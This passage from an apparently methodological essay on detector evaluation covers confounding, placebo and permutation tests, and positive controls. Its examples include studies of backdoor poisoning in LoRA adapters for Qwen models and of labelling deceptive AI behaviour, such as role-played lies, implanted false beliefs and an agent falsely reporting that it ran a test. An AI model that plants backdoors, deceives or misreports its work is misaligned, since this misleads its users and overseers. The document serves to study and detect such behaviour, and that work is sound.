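Part of it may come from unmeasured confounders, such as the room or unreported symptoms. To look for them, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's sound features with those of the most similar uninfected person. This should remove any sound found only in COVID-19 patients, yet a simple classifier's AUC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. They take the remaining 0.05 above chance as a sign of unmeasured confounding but call the evidence inconclusive. Real but weak signs of the disease might also remain if the most similar uninfected person happens to share them.

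To check whether the network had merely failed to learn better features, Coppock and colleagues retrained it on matched data. Its AUC rose to 0.635 on one matched test set and fell to 0.604 on the other, which suggests there was little more to learn. The check is limited, though, because the matched training set had only 5,198 people, and the researchers did not match it on recruitment source, to avoid shrinking it further. The strongest known artefact may therefore have remained in the training data.

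Matching on symptoms also removed some legitimate evidence, since COVID-19 does cause coughs. Coppock and colleagues did this deliberately because they wanted to know what audio adds to a questionnaire, where anyone can report a cough. In the simulated general population, where 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, the audio network had an AUC of 0.733. A classifier that used only reported symptoms and personal details reached 0.757, and adding the audio score raised this to 0.787. Recordings therefore carry information about infection, but most of it overlaps with what a short questionnaire provides.

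### A flawed function and its repair

The versions of a function before and after a security fix form a natural matched pair. PrimeVul contains 5,480 such pairs of C and C++ functions, and the two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. When Ding and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 on an older dataset, BigVul, its F1-score was 68.26% on BigVul's test set and 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its score on PrimeVul's test set to only 18.05%.

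This drop has several possible causes, though people often cite it as evidence that earlier detectors had learned nothing about flaws. Only about a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul really are, and 12.7% of those in its test set also appear in the training set. PrimeVul corrects both faults, and its test code is newer than its training code. These F1-scores also come from the full test sets, where most functions have no paired version.

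For each pair, a model can flag only the flawed version (correct), flag both, pass both, or flag only the repaired version (reversed). The table's first two rows are from PrimeVul's 564 test pairs, and the other rows are from a 1,000-pair set in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other columns, with a pair counting half if both versions get the same verdict.

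| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both passed | Reversed | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.61 |

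GPT-4 probably had a slight ability to tell the two versions in a pair apart. Ding and colleagues conclude that it did no better than random guessing, which got 22.7% of the pairs right, but that comparison is misleading because it ignores reversed pairs. A guesser that flags each function with probability $p$ gets, on average, $p(1-p)$ of pairs right and reverses just as many. Guessing with $p=0.5$ therefore produces more correct pairs than GPT-4 did, but also far more reversed ones. GPT-4's percentages correspond to 73 correct pairs and 47 reversed ones, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

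Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct pairs. For 37 of the 68 models they tested, the result was not clearly different from zero. Nearly all models gave the same verdict on both versions in a pair more often than independent guesses would, so their verdicts depended mainly on the text common to both.

The F1-score did not reveal this even on paired data. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions, and 0.16 with the share in which the model labelled both correctly. GPT-5.2 had an F1-score of 0.672 on the 1,000 pairs, about the same as the 0.67 it would get by flagging every function. Matched pairs are therefore not enough if the reported measure ignores the pairing.

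Some flaws may be impossible to see in one function because they depend on how the rest of the program uses it. Ding and colleagues suspect that the task is sometimes unanswerable. But Cichoń and Dmitruk also found information in the models' activations that the models' verdicts did not reflect. On pairs of equal length, a linear probe ranked 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. The verdicts of the same six open models gave pair accuracies between 50% and 57%.

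The probe may recognise repairs rather than flaws, because its signal follows the code that a repair adds. A new safety check is evidence that a function is no longer vulnerable. But the clean version in each pair is always the newer one, and a repair can also introduce newer function names or another programmer's style. The word-frequency result shows that wording differs consistently within pairs.

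Testing the probe on sham repairs, which are commits that add a check or rewrite a few lines in a function without fixing any flaw, would help to separate these explanations. If the probe also rated the version after each of these commits as safer than the one before, it would be responding to edits in general. Cichoń and Dmitruk also point out that the ranking task is easier than real use, because a probe only has to put two versions in order, whereas a security tool gets one function and needs a threshold.

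### Matching too much and covering too little

The COVID-19 study discarded evidence on purpose, but a builder can also discard it by accident. If lying makes answers longer, forcing lies and truthful answers to the same length removes a real sign of lying. Training each clean adapter until its weights are as large as those of a backdoored adapter would hide any weight growth that the backdoor causes. A builder should match properties that the pipeline sets, such as the requested length or the number of training steps, but not properties that the behaviour changes.

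This rule doesn't resolve every case. In the COVID-19 data, symptoms were both an effect of the disease and a reason for joining the study, so neither matching on them nor ignoring them gives the correct score. It is better to report both scores and explain what each one measures.

Matching also narrows the population that the results describe. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions but only 5,480 pairs, because some repairs deleted the function or rewrote more of it than the 80% rule allows. Its paired results therefore don't cover flaws that need a large repair. In the matched COVID-19 set, every infected person has an uninfected counterpart with the same recorded symptoms from the same recruitment source. Such counterparts were scarce among the volunteers, so the people who could be matched may differ from typical patients.

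A smaller set also raises the lowest false-positive rate a researcher can measure, which is 0.11% with 907 uninfected people and 1% with 100 pairs. Coppock and colleagues recommend planning for matching during recruitment, since matching afterwards throws away so much data.

Forked generation doesn't discard samples in this way, but its results cover only the cases the builder thought to generate, such as backdoors made with one training recipe.

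## Positive controls: was the behaviour there at all?

Even a perfectly matched test set is useless if the bad samples don't show the target behaviour. Training can fail without any visible sign, and a prompt meant to make a model lie may get a truthful answer. The resulting sample is a dud, but it is still labelled bad because the label records what the builder tried to do. If all the bad samples in a matched set are duds, the two classes are effectively the same, and even an ideal detector will get an AUC of about 0.5. A positive control guards against this by checking either that the bad samples show the behaviour or that the instrument finds a difference known to be there.

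### How duds lower a score

Suppose a share $q$ of the bad samples are duds, and duds score like clean samples. Now compare a random bad sample with a random clean one. With probability $1-q$ the bad sample works, and its chance of scoring higher is the detector's true AUC. With probability $q$ it is a dud, and the comparison is a coin toss. The observed AUC is therefore

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{obs}}=(1-q)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{true}}+\frac q2$$

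If 30% of the bad samples don't show the behaviour, a detector with a true AUC of 0.92 gets $0.7\times0.92+0.3\times0.5=0.794$. Someone who didn't know about those samples would call the detector mediocre.

The TPR at a fixed FPR also falls, because duds raise alarms only as often as clean samples do. If 30% of the positive samples are duds, a detector that catches 60% of working samples at an FPR of 1% will seem to catch $0.7\times0.60+0.3\times0.01$, or about 42%.

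The formula treats the bad class as a mixture of truly bad and clean samples. This is a standard model of wrong labels, and *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) uses the same form. Under this model, duds don't change which detector is best. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites a proof that optimising the AUC on such labels leads to the same detector as optimising it on correct ones. But duds make detectors harder to tell apart. With 30% duds, a difference of 0.04 in AUC between two detectors shrinks to 0.028, and establishing it takes roughly twice as many samples.

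A builder who knows $q$ can solve the formula for the true AUC. Identifying the duds, removing them and scoring the rest is safer, because it doesn't assume that duds score like clean samples. No correction is possible for a class made up entirely of duds, like the one in MxGuru's project, because with $q=1$ every detector scores 0.5.

### Using duds to test the detector

Duds are worth keeping for a separate test. They have been through the same pipeline as the working bad samples but lack the behaviour, so a detector that responds only to the behaviour should rank them no higher than clean samples. If the detector flags duds as readily as working samples, it must be responding to something else the pipeline left behind.

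The dilution formula gives a quick version of this test. With 30% duds, a detector that treats duds as clean can't be expected to exceed an AUC of $1-0.3/2=0.85$. If a detector scores 0.97, its AUC for the duds alone against the clean samples must be at least 0.90.

Comparing duds with working samples is also useful, because they share most of the bad pipeline's artefacts. The match isn't perfect, though, because the detector may respond to whatever made the duds fail, such as a shorter training run. A dud may also have the behaviour in a form too weak for the builder's crude check to find.

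### Adapters with a failed backdoor

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides a small test of this kind. Lelle trained clean and poisoned adapters for the language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. One of the study's detectors, like the one in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, uses only the weights and never runs the model. It measures the size of the adapter's change to each of 196 weight matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. Its score is the standard deviation of these sizes, so it is high when training changed some matrices much more than others.

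This statistic did best of 19 candidates, separating 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones with an AUC of 1.000. The adapters were fairly well matched. They shared the same base model, ordinary training examples and training settings, and three of the clean adapters had the same random seeds as poisoned ones.

Lelle had also trained one adapter each with only 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, and tested their backdoors on 60 prompts. The backdoors worked on zero, zero and one of the prompts, respectively. A clean adapter also gave the "backdoored" answer once, so none of the three adapters has a working backdoor, although zero successes in 60 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Adapters with more poisoned examples had backdoors that worked every time, so the test could detect a working backdoor.

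| Poisoned examples | Adapters | Does the backdoor work? | Weight statistic (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | no | 1.024 to 1.052 |
| 3 | 1 | no | 1.060 |
| 5 | 1 | no | 1.101 |
| 10 | 1 | no | 1.113 |
| 15 | 4 | sometimes | 1.072 to 1.086 |
| 20 | 4 | sometimes | 1.078 to 1.088 |
| 25 | 1 | yes | 1.111 |
| 50 | 1 | yes | 1.133 |

All three duds score above every clean adapter, so the AUC for duds against clean adapters is also 1.000. As the number of poisoned examples rose from 10 to 25, the backdoor went from useless to fully reliable, but the statistic hardly changed. The ten adapters in the last four rows score higher than the three duds in 13 of 30 pairwise comparisons, an AUC of 0.43. On this evidence, the statistic doesn't measure whether an adapter has a working backdoor.

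The study's other detector runs the adapter with a set of test phrases and measures how often they change its answers. It gave the dud with 5 poisoned examples almost the same score as a clean adapter. Lelle counts this as a success, because a failed backdoor should not raise an alarm. By that standard, the weight statistic raises false alarms on all three duds, though Lelle doesn't draw this conclusion.

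### What the weight statistic may have measured

The most natural explanation is that the statistic responds to poisoned training data, whether or not a backdoor results. Unexpected answers produce large error signals, which can change the weights even if the model never learns the intended behaviour. Training clean adapters on a few ordinary examples with wrong labels would test this. If they scored as high as the duds, the statistic would be a sign of contradictory training data, which can easily arise without an attack.

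Exposure doesn't fully explain the scores, because adapters with 15 or 20 poisoned examples scored lower than those with 5 or 10. Most of the lower-scoring group came from a later round of training, so perhaps something differed between the rounds, but Lelle reports the same settings for both.

Alternatively, the duds may contain a partial backdoor. The check counts only answers that the trigger changed, so it would miss a trigger that made the planted answer more likely but not the most likely. Measuring the probabilities of the answers would detect such an effect. But a partial backdoor shouldn't score higher than a more effective one, and the dud with 10 examples did.

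Four clean adapters are also too few to establish the normal range of scores. If all adapters came from one distribution, a new one would have a one in five chance of scoring above the highest of four others. The dud with 3 poisoned examples scores only about 1.5 standard deviations above the clean average, so its score may be normal. The other two duds score more than 5 standard deviations above that average, which is harder to attribute to chance, even with a standard deviation estimated from four adapters.

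The clean adapters also all had the same rank, 16, a setting that determines how many weights an adapter has. When Lelle applied the same threshold to adapters of other ranks, it flagged every clean one at rank 32 and missed every poisoned one at rank 8. Anyone using the detector would at least have to recalibrate it for each rank.

Lelle then repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, with 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The AUC fell to 0.64, and 11 of the poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. Duds can't explain the drop, because the dilution formula would raise the AUC only to about 0.71 even if all six adapters with 3 or 5 poisoned examples were duds, and at least one of them was not. Most of the other backdoors worked well, so the detector did miss working backdoors.

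The random seed had more influence on the larger model than the poisoning did. Adapters with the same seed differed by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ across all amounts of poisoning, while adapters with the same amount of poisoning but different seeds differed by up to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. Between 3 and 15 poisoned examples, the average over the same three seeds rose by only 0.7 × 10⁻⁶, although the backdoor went from rarely working to nearly always working.

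Lelle considers three explanations for the lower AUC. The first is a shortage of clean adapters, which Lelle rejects because the clean scores already cover most of the range of the poisoned ones. Lelle finds more support for the second, that the trace is weaker in a larger model and gets lost among differences between seeds. The data partly support the third, that the backdoor changes different matrices in the larger model. The clean and poisoned scores do overlap, but with four clean adapters the AUC has a standard error of about 0.14, so the true value could also plausibly be 0.5 or 0.85.

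The results on a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, are inconclusive. The original statistic had an AUC of 0.556, while four others perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. A useless statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters above the clean ones by chance one time in 20, and Lelle had 19 candidate statistics to choose from.

The small model therefore gives fairly good evidence that the statistic responds to something other than a working backdoor, but this evidence comes from only two or three poisoned adapters whose backdoors didn't work. Training several more adapters at each low level of poisoning, along with a few dozen varied clean ones, would take little extra work and give a much firmer answer.

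### A positive control that was itself confounded

A positive control can also test the instrument by giving it a case with a known answer. This is only useful if the builder actually knows the answer, as researchers found when they examined classifiers that diagnose melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs.

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out which skin features melanoma classifiers respond to. They used an image generator with a separate control for each of seven features that dermatologists look for. They turned up one control at a time, held the others fixed, and measured how much the classifier's output changed. To check this method, they trained classifiers to recognise a single known feature and tested whether the method would identify it.

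One of these test classifiers was for blue-whitish veil, a hazy discoloration. It learned to separate the quarter of training images that another model had scored highest for the veil from the quarter scored lowest. Rahman and colleagues had decided in advance that the method was valid only if the correct feature had the largest effect in at least three of four sets of starting conditions. The veil classifier failed in all four, so the method was invalid by their rule.

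The classifier's training data was at least partly at fault. Almost no images showed a veil, and only 41 of 33,126 had an estimated value of 0.5 or more. The top and bottom quarters therefore differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. A classifier trained on them would mostly learn about blood vessels and other features that correlate with the label. The method reported much larger effects for blood vessels and pigmentation than for veil, and that result may well have been correct.

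TCAV, an older method, passed the same faulty test. It takes example images of each feature as input, and Rahman and colleagues had picked these using the same estimates that defined the classifier's labels. So the examples of "veil" and the classifier's training data shared confounding. With a bad positive control, a method that works can therefore fail, while another passes because it repeats the error in the control.

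For new test classifiers, Rahman and colleagues paired images with the same diagnosis that differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in one feature and by no more than 0.158 in any of the other six. The method identified the correct feature for all 16 classifiers, four for each of four features, while TCAV did so for 11. When a second model supplied the labels, the method was also right for all 12 classifiers covering three of the features. There were too few pairs to test the fourth, regression structures.

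The 28 successes are weaker evidence than 28 independent tests would be, because classifiers for the same feature shared their training pairs. Rahman and colleagues treat the feature, not the classifier, as the unit of validation. They chose the matched design after the first test failed. They never repeated the test for veil, because the generator's veil control didn't work well, so the original failure may have had two causes.

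They also ran the method on 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, so there was no real feature to find. Four of them would still have passed as pigmentation classifiers, so a single pass on pigmentation means little. A stricter measure compared the correct feature's effect with the next largest effect, relative to how much the classifier's output normally varies. It separated all the real test classifiers for pigment network and blood vessels, and seven of the eight for pigmentation, from all the shuffled ones. For regression structures, the margin was close to zero.

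The first negative control, a single shuffled classifier, did not reveal this problem. Its largest effect was 0.023 times the typical value for melanoma classifiers, far below the limit of 0.25. But its output hardly varied for any image, and correcting for that raised the ratio to 0.47. A detector that seems not to react to clean samples may likewise just have a narrow range of scores.

### When nobody can confirm the behaviour

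A builder can check a backdoor by counting how often the planted answer appears. Deception is harder to confirm because it depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

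A misleading act may be only a reflex. For example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, a reflex is more likely. The same doubt applies to models trained to misbehave after a trigger, such as Anthropic's sleeper agents.

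Role-play is another difficulty. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest, but the model also described its own posture and gaze, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked models how plausible the prompts were, all but one judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive, because a model may not consider whether a scene is realistic until someone asks.

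A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. By contrast, a simple request to stop role-playing nearly always ended the roles that MASK assigns. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its false statement was honest, and a sample labelled as a lie would not contain one.

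Some researchers label samples using the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A stated plan to deceive is usually clear evidence. But then every sample labelled deceptive contains such a statement, and any deception the model didn't write down counts as clean. This confounds the data, because a detector could get a perfect score by recognising the statement.

Another approach is to train a model on invented documents until it believes a chosen falsehood, so that the builder knows when the model is contradicting its own belief. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which this training sometimes failed, especially with implausible claims. The implanted belief therefore needs a positive control too. If the model has also learned to hide the belief, asking about it won't help, and the builder has to look for its effects in the model's other answers. For instance, a model trained to believe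 that its user is a woman may adapt its answers to a woman even if it won't say that it believes this.

While these labels remain uncertain, we don't know the share of duds, so the dilution formula gives only a range for the true AUC. If between 0 and 40% of the bad samples are duds, an observed AUC of 0.75 could mean a true AUC anywhere from 0.75 to 0.92. Even this range assumes that duds score like honest answers, which may be wrong for role-played lies. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet test whether detectors built on simple cases work on strategic deception, not that they will fail.

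A narrower target is easier to check. When an AI agent reports that it ran a test and its log shows that it didn't, the report is false whatever the agent intended. A detector validated on such cases detects false reports, and its builder can at least find the positive samples that don't contain one.

### Sorting the bad samples

Measuring the behaviour in each bad sample gives four possible results instead of just catch or miss. The bottom row of the table stays empty if the test set has no duds, so it is worth making some duds deliberately, for example by giving models the sham training described earlier.

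| Sample labelled bad | Detector raises an alarm | Detector raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour present** | A catch, though an artefact could also have caused it. *Example: the weight statistic on working backdoors in the 1.5B model.* | A real miss. *Example: the same statistic on many working backdoors in the 7B model.* |
| **Behaviour absent** | The detector is responding to something else, such as exposure to poisoned data, or the check missed a weak form of the behaviour. *Example: the weight statistic on the dud with 10 poisoned examples.* | The correct result, which an unchecked label would count as a miss. *Example: Lelle's test-phrase detector on the dud with 5 poisoned examples.* |

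## How to check what a reported score reflects

A reader who suspects that a score comes from artefacts can run the checks below, listed roughly in order of effort. Some need only the published samples and scores, while others need new samples or training runs. All of them assume that the bad samples show the target behaviour, so a builder should first look for any that don't.

### Blind baselines

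A blind baseline uses only information that can't carry the target behaviour, such as the length, format, date or source of each sample. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure for text. The researcher cuts every training and test sample down to a chosen part of the input, trains a new classifier from scratch and scores it on the reduced test samples.

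If the baseline beats guessing, the data contain an artefact, as in the membership-inference datasets described earlier. A baseline near chance is weaker evidence that the data are clean, because it rules out only artefacts that this classifier could learn from the features it was given, and some artefacts exist only in the combination of two parts.

Feng and colleagues built such a case from SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together always determined the label, but neither word revealed it alone. For instance, when the premise contained word A, word B in the hypothesis meant "implies", F meant "contradicts" and D meant "neither".

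The original SNLI has a milder version of this problem. A classifier given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first classifier's errors. Given only "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", the second classifier correctly predicted "contradicts", probably because children near cameras in the training data tend to smile.

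A high baseline score doesn't prove that the detector uses the artefact. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label but left the hypothesis alone. A model that relied on the hypothesis would mostly repeat its old answer, which was now wrong. A model trained on full examples instead got 73% of the 300 edited examples right on average, but only 42% when the label changed from "neither" to "implies".

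This is less reassuring for data from two separate pipelines. In SNLI, predicting from the hypothesis alone gives the wrong answer about 30% of the time, and those errors can lead a model to learn other features during training. A pipeline artefact may predict the label correctly for every sample, which would leave no such errors to learn from.

A baseline's AUC can also fall below 0.5. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, examined GooseReason, a set of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer is a passage from a real document and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier used five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, to separate real passages from generated ones. Its AUC was 0.562 overall but 0.416 on programming questions, where Xin found that a typical wrong answer differed from the right one by a single token.

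Near-identical answers alone would give a score of 0.5, and with over 100,000 programming answers, chance can't explain the gap from 0.5. The cause may be how the data was split. If answers to the same question were in both the training and test sets, a flexible classifier could memorise a generated wrong answer and then mistake the nearly identical right answer for a generated one. That would be consistent with the score of 0.503 that logistic regression, a simpler classifier, got on the same questions.

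### Placebo tests

In a placebo test, the builder runs clean samples through both pipelines, labels those from the bad samples' pipeline "bad", and trains the detector to separate the two groups. No sample has the target behaviour, so any held-out AUC reliably above 0.5 comes from the pipelines. Unlike a blind baseline, this test doesn't require anyone to guess the artefact, because the detector gets its usual input. A detector trained only on clean samples needs no retraining, since the builder can compare its scores on the two groups.

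A high placebo AUC means that the pipelines leave traces that this kind of detector can learn. The builder then runs the original detector on the same samples and counts the alarms to find out whether it learned those traces. A placebo AUC near 0.5 suggests that the pipelines leave no such traces, but it doesn't rule out traces of the step that creates the behaviour unless the clean samples went through a sham version of that step.

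A researcher who lacks clean samples from both pipelines can at least test whether a classifier can tell the sources apart. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, used a linear classifier on features of Llama-3.1-8B's activations to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. The classifier was 96.6% accurate, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The datasets may also contain different kinds of attack, which would be legitimate evidence, so this isn't a true placebo test. Repeating it with only harmless prompts would come closer.

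Sham samples can also be used to set a detector's threshold. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) looks for a mark in models that learned from another model's labels. It compares each suspect with separately trained clean and sham models from the same family. All eight marked models scored above every reference model, and none of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold. These 40 models are a weaker control than they may appear, because a false alarm seems more likely on an unmarked model from the same family, and all of those were used to set the threshold.

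A different placebo tests the calculation. *CleanScore* (2026) audits whether models do better on a benchmark's public questions than on private versions of them. For the placebo, it collects a model's answers to several private versions of a question, picks one version at random, and treats it as the public original. The apparent advantage must be exactly zero when averaged over all possible picks, so any other result reveals an error in the procedure. This check can't detect confounding, such as public questions that are easier than the private ones.

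CleanScore's validation also shows why a sham needs several training runs. The study trained small models on some of the test questions and compared them with models trained on similar arithmetic but not on those questions. The effect of exposure was clear in one model family. In the other, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the estimate was larger but its interval included zero, because results varied about four times as much between runs.

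### AUC within groups

If the suspected artefact was recorded for each sample, a reader can compute the AUC using only pairs of one bad and one clean sample with the same artefact value. This requires each sample's score but no retraining.

*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (Mozaffari and Nadi, 2026) gives an example from eye tracking. Programmers read two short programs and answered a question about each. A classifier using only how widely their gaze spread across the screen seemed to predict whether they answered correctly, with an AUC of 0.716.

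But the programs differed in difficulty. Readers answered 92 of 133 questions correctly for one program and 32 of 138 for the other. By the earlier formula for a single channel, predicting correct answers from the program alone gives an AUC of 0.73. Among readings of the same program, the classifier's AUC was 0.490 (95% interval 0.398 to 0.581). Mozaffari and Nadi also replaced every reading with random points inside the rectangle that the code occupied on the screen. The same measure of spread then identified the program perfectly, although the points contained no gaze data.

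A within-group AUC near 0.5 means that the score doesn't detectably separate normal from anomalous samples when the artefact is held constant. The interval here doesn't rule out a weak signal. A high within-group AUC means that this artefact alone doesn't explain the score, though another artefact could. The check can't be done when every group contains only one class, because no group has both a normal and an anomalous sample to compare.

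### Shuffling labels within groups

An ordinary permutation test shuffles all the labels many times and compares the real AUC with the AUCs from the shuffled labels. A significant result doesn't rule out confounding, because an artefact can raise the real AUC above the others as easily as real evidence can. Korkmaz simulated data with no genuine signal but let the labels leak through laboratory batches or repeated measurements of the same person. The test gave a significant result in 92% to 99% of these datasets.

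A restricted permutation test shuffles labels only among samples with the same artefact value. This keeps the link between artefact and label but breaks any direct link between label and behaviour. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, describes the procedure:

1. Split the data into training and test sets.
2. Shuffle the labels within each artefact group, separately in the two sets.
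3. Train a new detector on the shuffled training labels and compute its AUC on the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat many times to get the null distribution, the range of AUCs to expect if the label matters only through the artefact.

In one of Chaibub Neto's simulations, the null distribution was centred near 0.9 and the observed AUC was about 0.98, so the classifier had learned something beyond the strong confounder. In another, the observed AUC of 0.75 fell inside the null distribution, with a p-value of 0.59, so the classifier had detected only the confounder. The retraining in step 3 takes the most computation, but skipping it makes the test less reliable. When Korkmaz shuffled labels against fixed predictions in an ordinary permutation test, false positives occurred in 6% to 10.5% of cases instead of the intended 5%.

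It is tempting to read the centre of the null as the artefact's share of the score, and Chaibub Neto originally did. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) even built a formal test on it, which concludes that a classifier has learned the confounder if the null lies significantly away from chance. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) objected that shuffling within groups doesn't fully remove the dependence it is meant to remove. Later that year, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, showed that the estimate is biased. For a feature $X$, label $Y$ and artefact $A$, all scaled to variance 1 and linearly related, the average covariance after shuffling is

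$$\theta_{XA}\,\theta_{AY}+\theta_{XY}\,\theta_{AY}^2$$

where each $\theta$ is the strength of one direct link. The first term is what the artefact contributes. The second is part of the behaviour's own effect, which survives because the shuffled labels still follow the artefact, and in the original data the behaviour does too.

The earlier worked example shows how large this bias can be. A detector that uses only the behavioural measurement $B$ has an AUC of 0.76, which is entirely legitimate because the detector doesn't use the artefact. After the labels are shuffled within groups, 98% of the samples with the artefact still have the label "bad", and nearly all of them really are bad and have a raised $B$. A detector trained on $B$ would therefore still predict the shuffled labels, with an AUC of about 0.74. Someone who took this null AUC as the artefact's share would attribute nearly all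 of the original score to an artefact that the detector doesn't use.

Comparing the observed AUC with the null is still a useful test of whether the score contains anything beyond the recorded artefact. To find out whether the detector responds to the artefact, Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend testing for conditional independence, which means answering two questions.

| With the artefact fixed, does the score vary with the label? | With the label fixed, does the score vary with the artefact? | Interpretation |
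|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The detector responds to the behaviour or to an unrecorded artefact |
| no | yes | The detector responds only to the artefact |
| yes | yes | It responds to the artefact and to something else |

They used these tests to check three corrections for age in a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. Matching passed the tests. Reweighting the participants seemed to work until a test for non-linear links showed that age still predicted the diagnosis. The third method, which subtracts the estimated effect of age from each feature, did not stop the classifier from learning age.

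### When guessing does not give 0.5

Even a correctly run permutation test can have a null distribution centred away from 0.5 for reasons unrelated to the detector. Mozaffari and Nadi found some centred above 0.5 and others below it.

One study tried to distinguish native from non-native readers of English, and its null AUC averaged 0.41. The study used cross-validation, in which a different model scores each part of the data (fold), then pooled all the scores into one AUC. The mix of native and non-native readers differed between folds.

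An extreme case shows why this lowers the AUC. Suppose five bad and five clean samples have no useful features, so a model can only predict the share of bad samples in its training data. If each fold is one sample, leaving out a bad one makes that share 4/9, and leaving out a clean one makes it 5/9. Every bad sample then scores lower than every clean one, and the pooled AUC is 0. Mozaffari and Nadi avoided the bias by giving all folds a similar class mix and comparing only samples from the same fold. This brought the null AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51 wherever the labels were freely exchangeable.

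Nulls were above 0.5 when shuffling preserved differences between groups in how often each result occurred. In a test of reading comprehension, Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled each person's results among the passages that person had read. This partly preserved differences between passages in how often people did well, and the null averaged up to 0.62. One classifier's score of 0.587 on this task looks slightly better than guessing, but about 99% of the shuffled scores were at least as high. For the two programs, shuffling answers within each program gave a null of 0.71 for the measure of gaze spread, so its observed score of 0.716 was unremarkable.

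### Leaving out a pipeline

In a stricter test, the builder trains on all sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. A source may be a laboratory, a hospital, a text collection or a training script. Each source needs both bad and clean samples. If a source supplies only one class, the builder has to leave it out together with a source of the other class. Devbunova's repaired probe would need this version.

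Evaluators should report the result for each source, because a good average can hide a complete failure on one of them. The number of sources also limits the precision of any estimate for a new source, so even ten thousand samples from three laboratories give little information about performance on samples from a fourth.

A drop in the score doesn't prove that the detector relied on artefacts, because any distribution shift can lower a score. Training a fresh detector on the new source can help explain the drop. If the fresh detector also does badly, the behaviour may be harder to detect there. If the original detector's score holds up, the artefact may be present in every source, like the short silences that all the speech generators shared. Running the blind baseline through the same test helps to rule this out, because a baseline that also does well on the left-out source is using an artefact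 that carries over.

### Removing or transplanting a feature

The checks so far look for associations. A more direct check is to change the suspected feature in individual samples and see whether the score changes. Removing the feature from bad samples shows whether the detector can still flag them without it, and copying it into clean samples shows whether it is enough to trigger an alarm. Swapping the letters on COVID-19 X-rays was a test of the second kind.

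Removing a feature tests different things depending on whether the builder retrains the detector. Keeping the original detector tests whether it relies on the feature, but the edited samples may be unlike anything it has seen, which alone may change the score. Retraining on edited samples avoids this problem, but it measures how well a detector could do without the feature. Mozaffari and Nadi stress that the lack of a drop after retraining doesn't show that the original detector ignored the feature, because the new one may have switched to another feature that carries the same information.

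An edit can also add information. One classifier distinguished people watching a video from people playing a game, using the average time the eye rested on a point and the average distance between successive points. Randomly reordering the points raised the AUC from 0.886 to 1.000, although it should have destroyed information. In random order, the average distance between successive points measures how widely the gaze was spread, and spread separated the two groups perfectly on this task.

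Xin used both removal and transplant to test whether a language model would exploit the difference between real and generated answers in GooseReason. Xin trained one copy of a small model on the original questions and another on a version with every answer reworded, then tested both on reworded questions in which one wrong answer had its original wording restored. A model that favoured that wording should have lost accuracy. The copy trained on the original questions lost 2.1 percentage points, less than the 2.7 lost by the other copy, so Xin concludes that the artefact was detectable but that the model did not use it.

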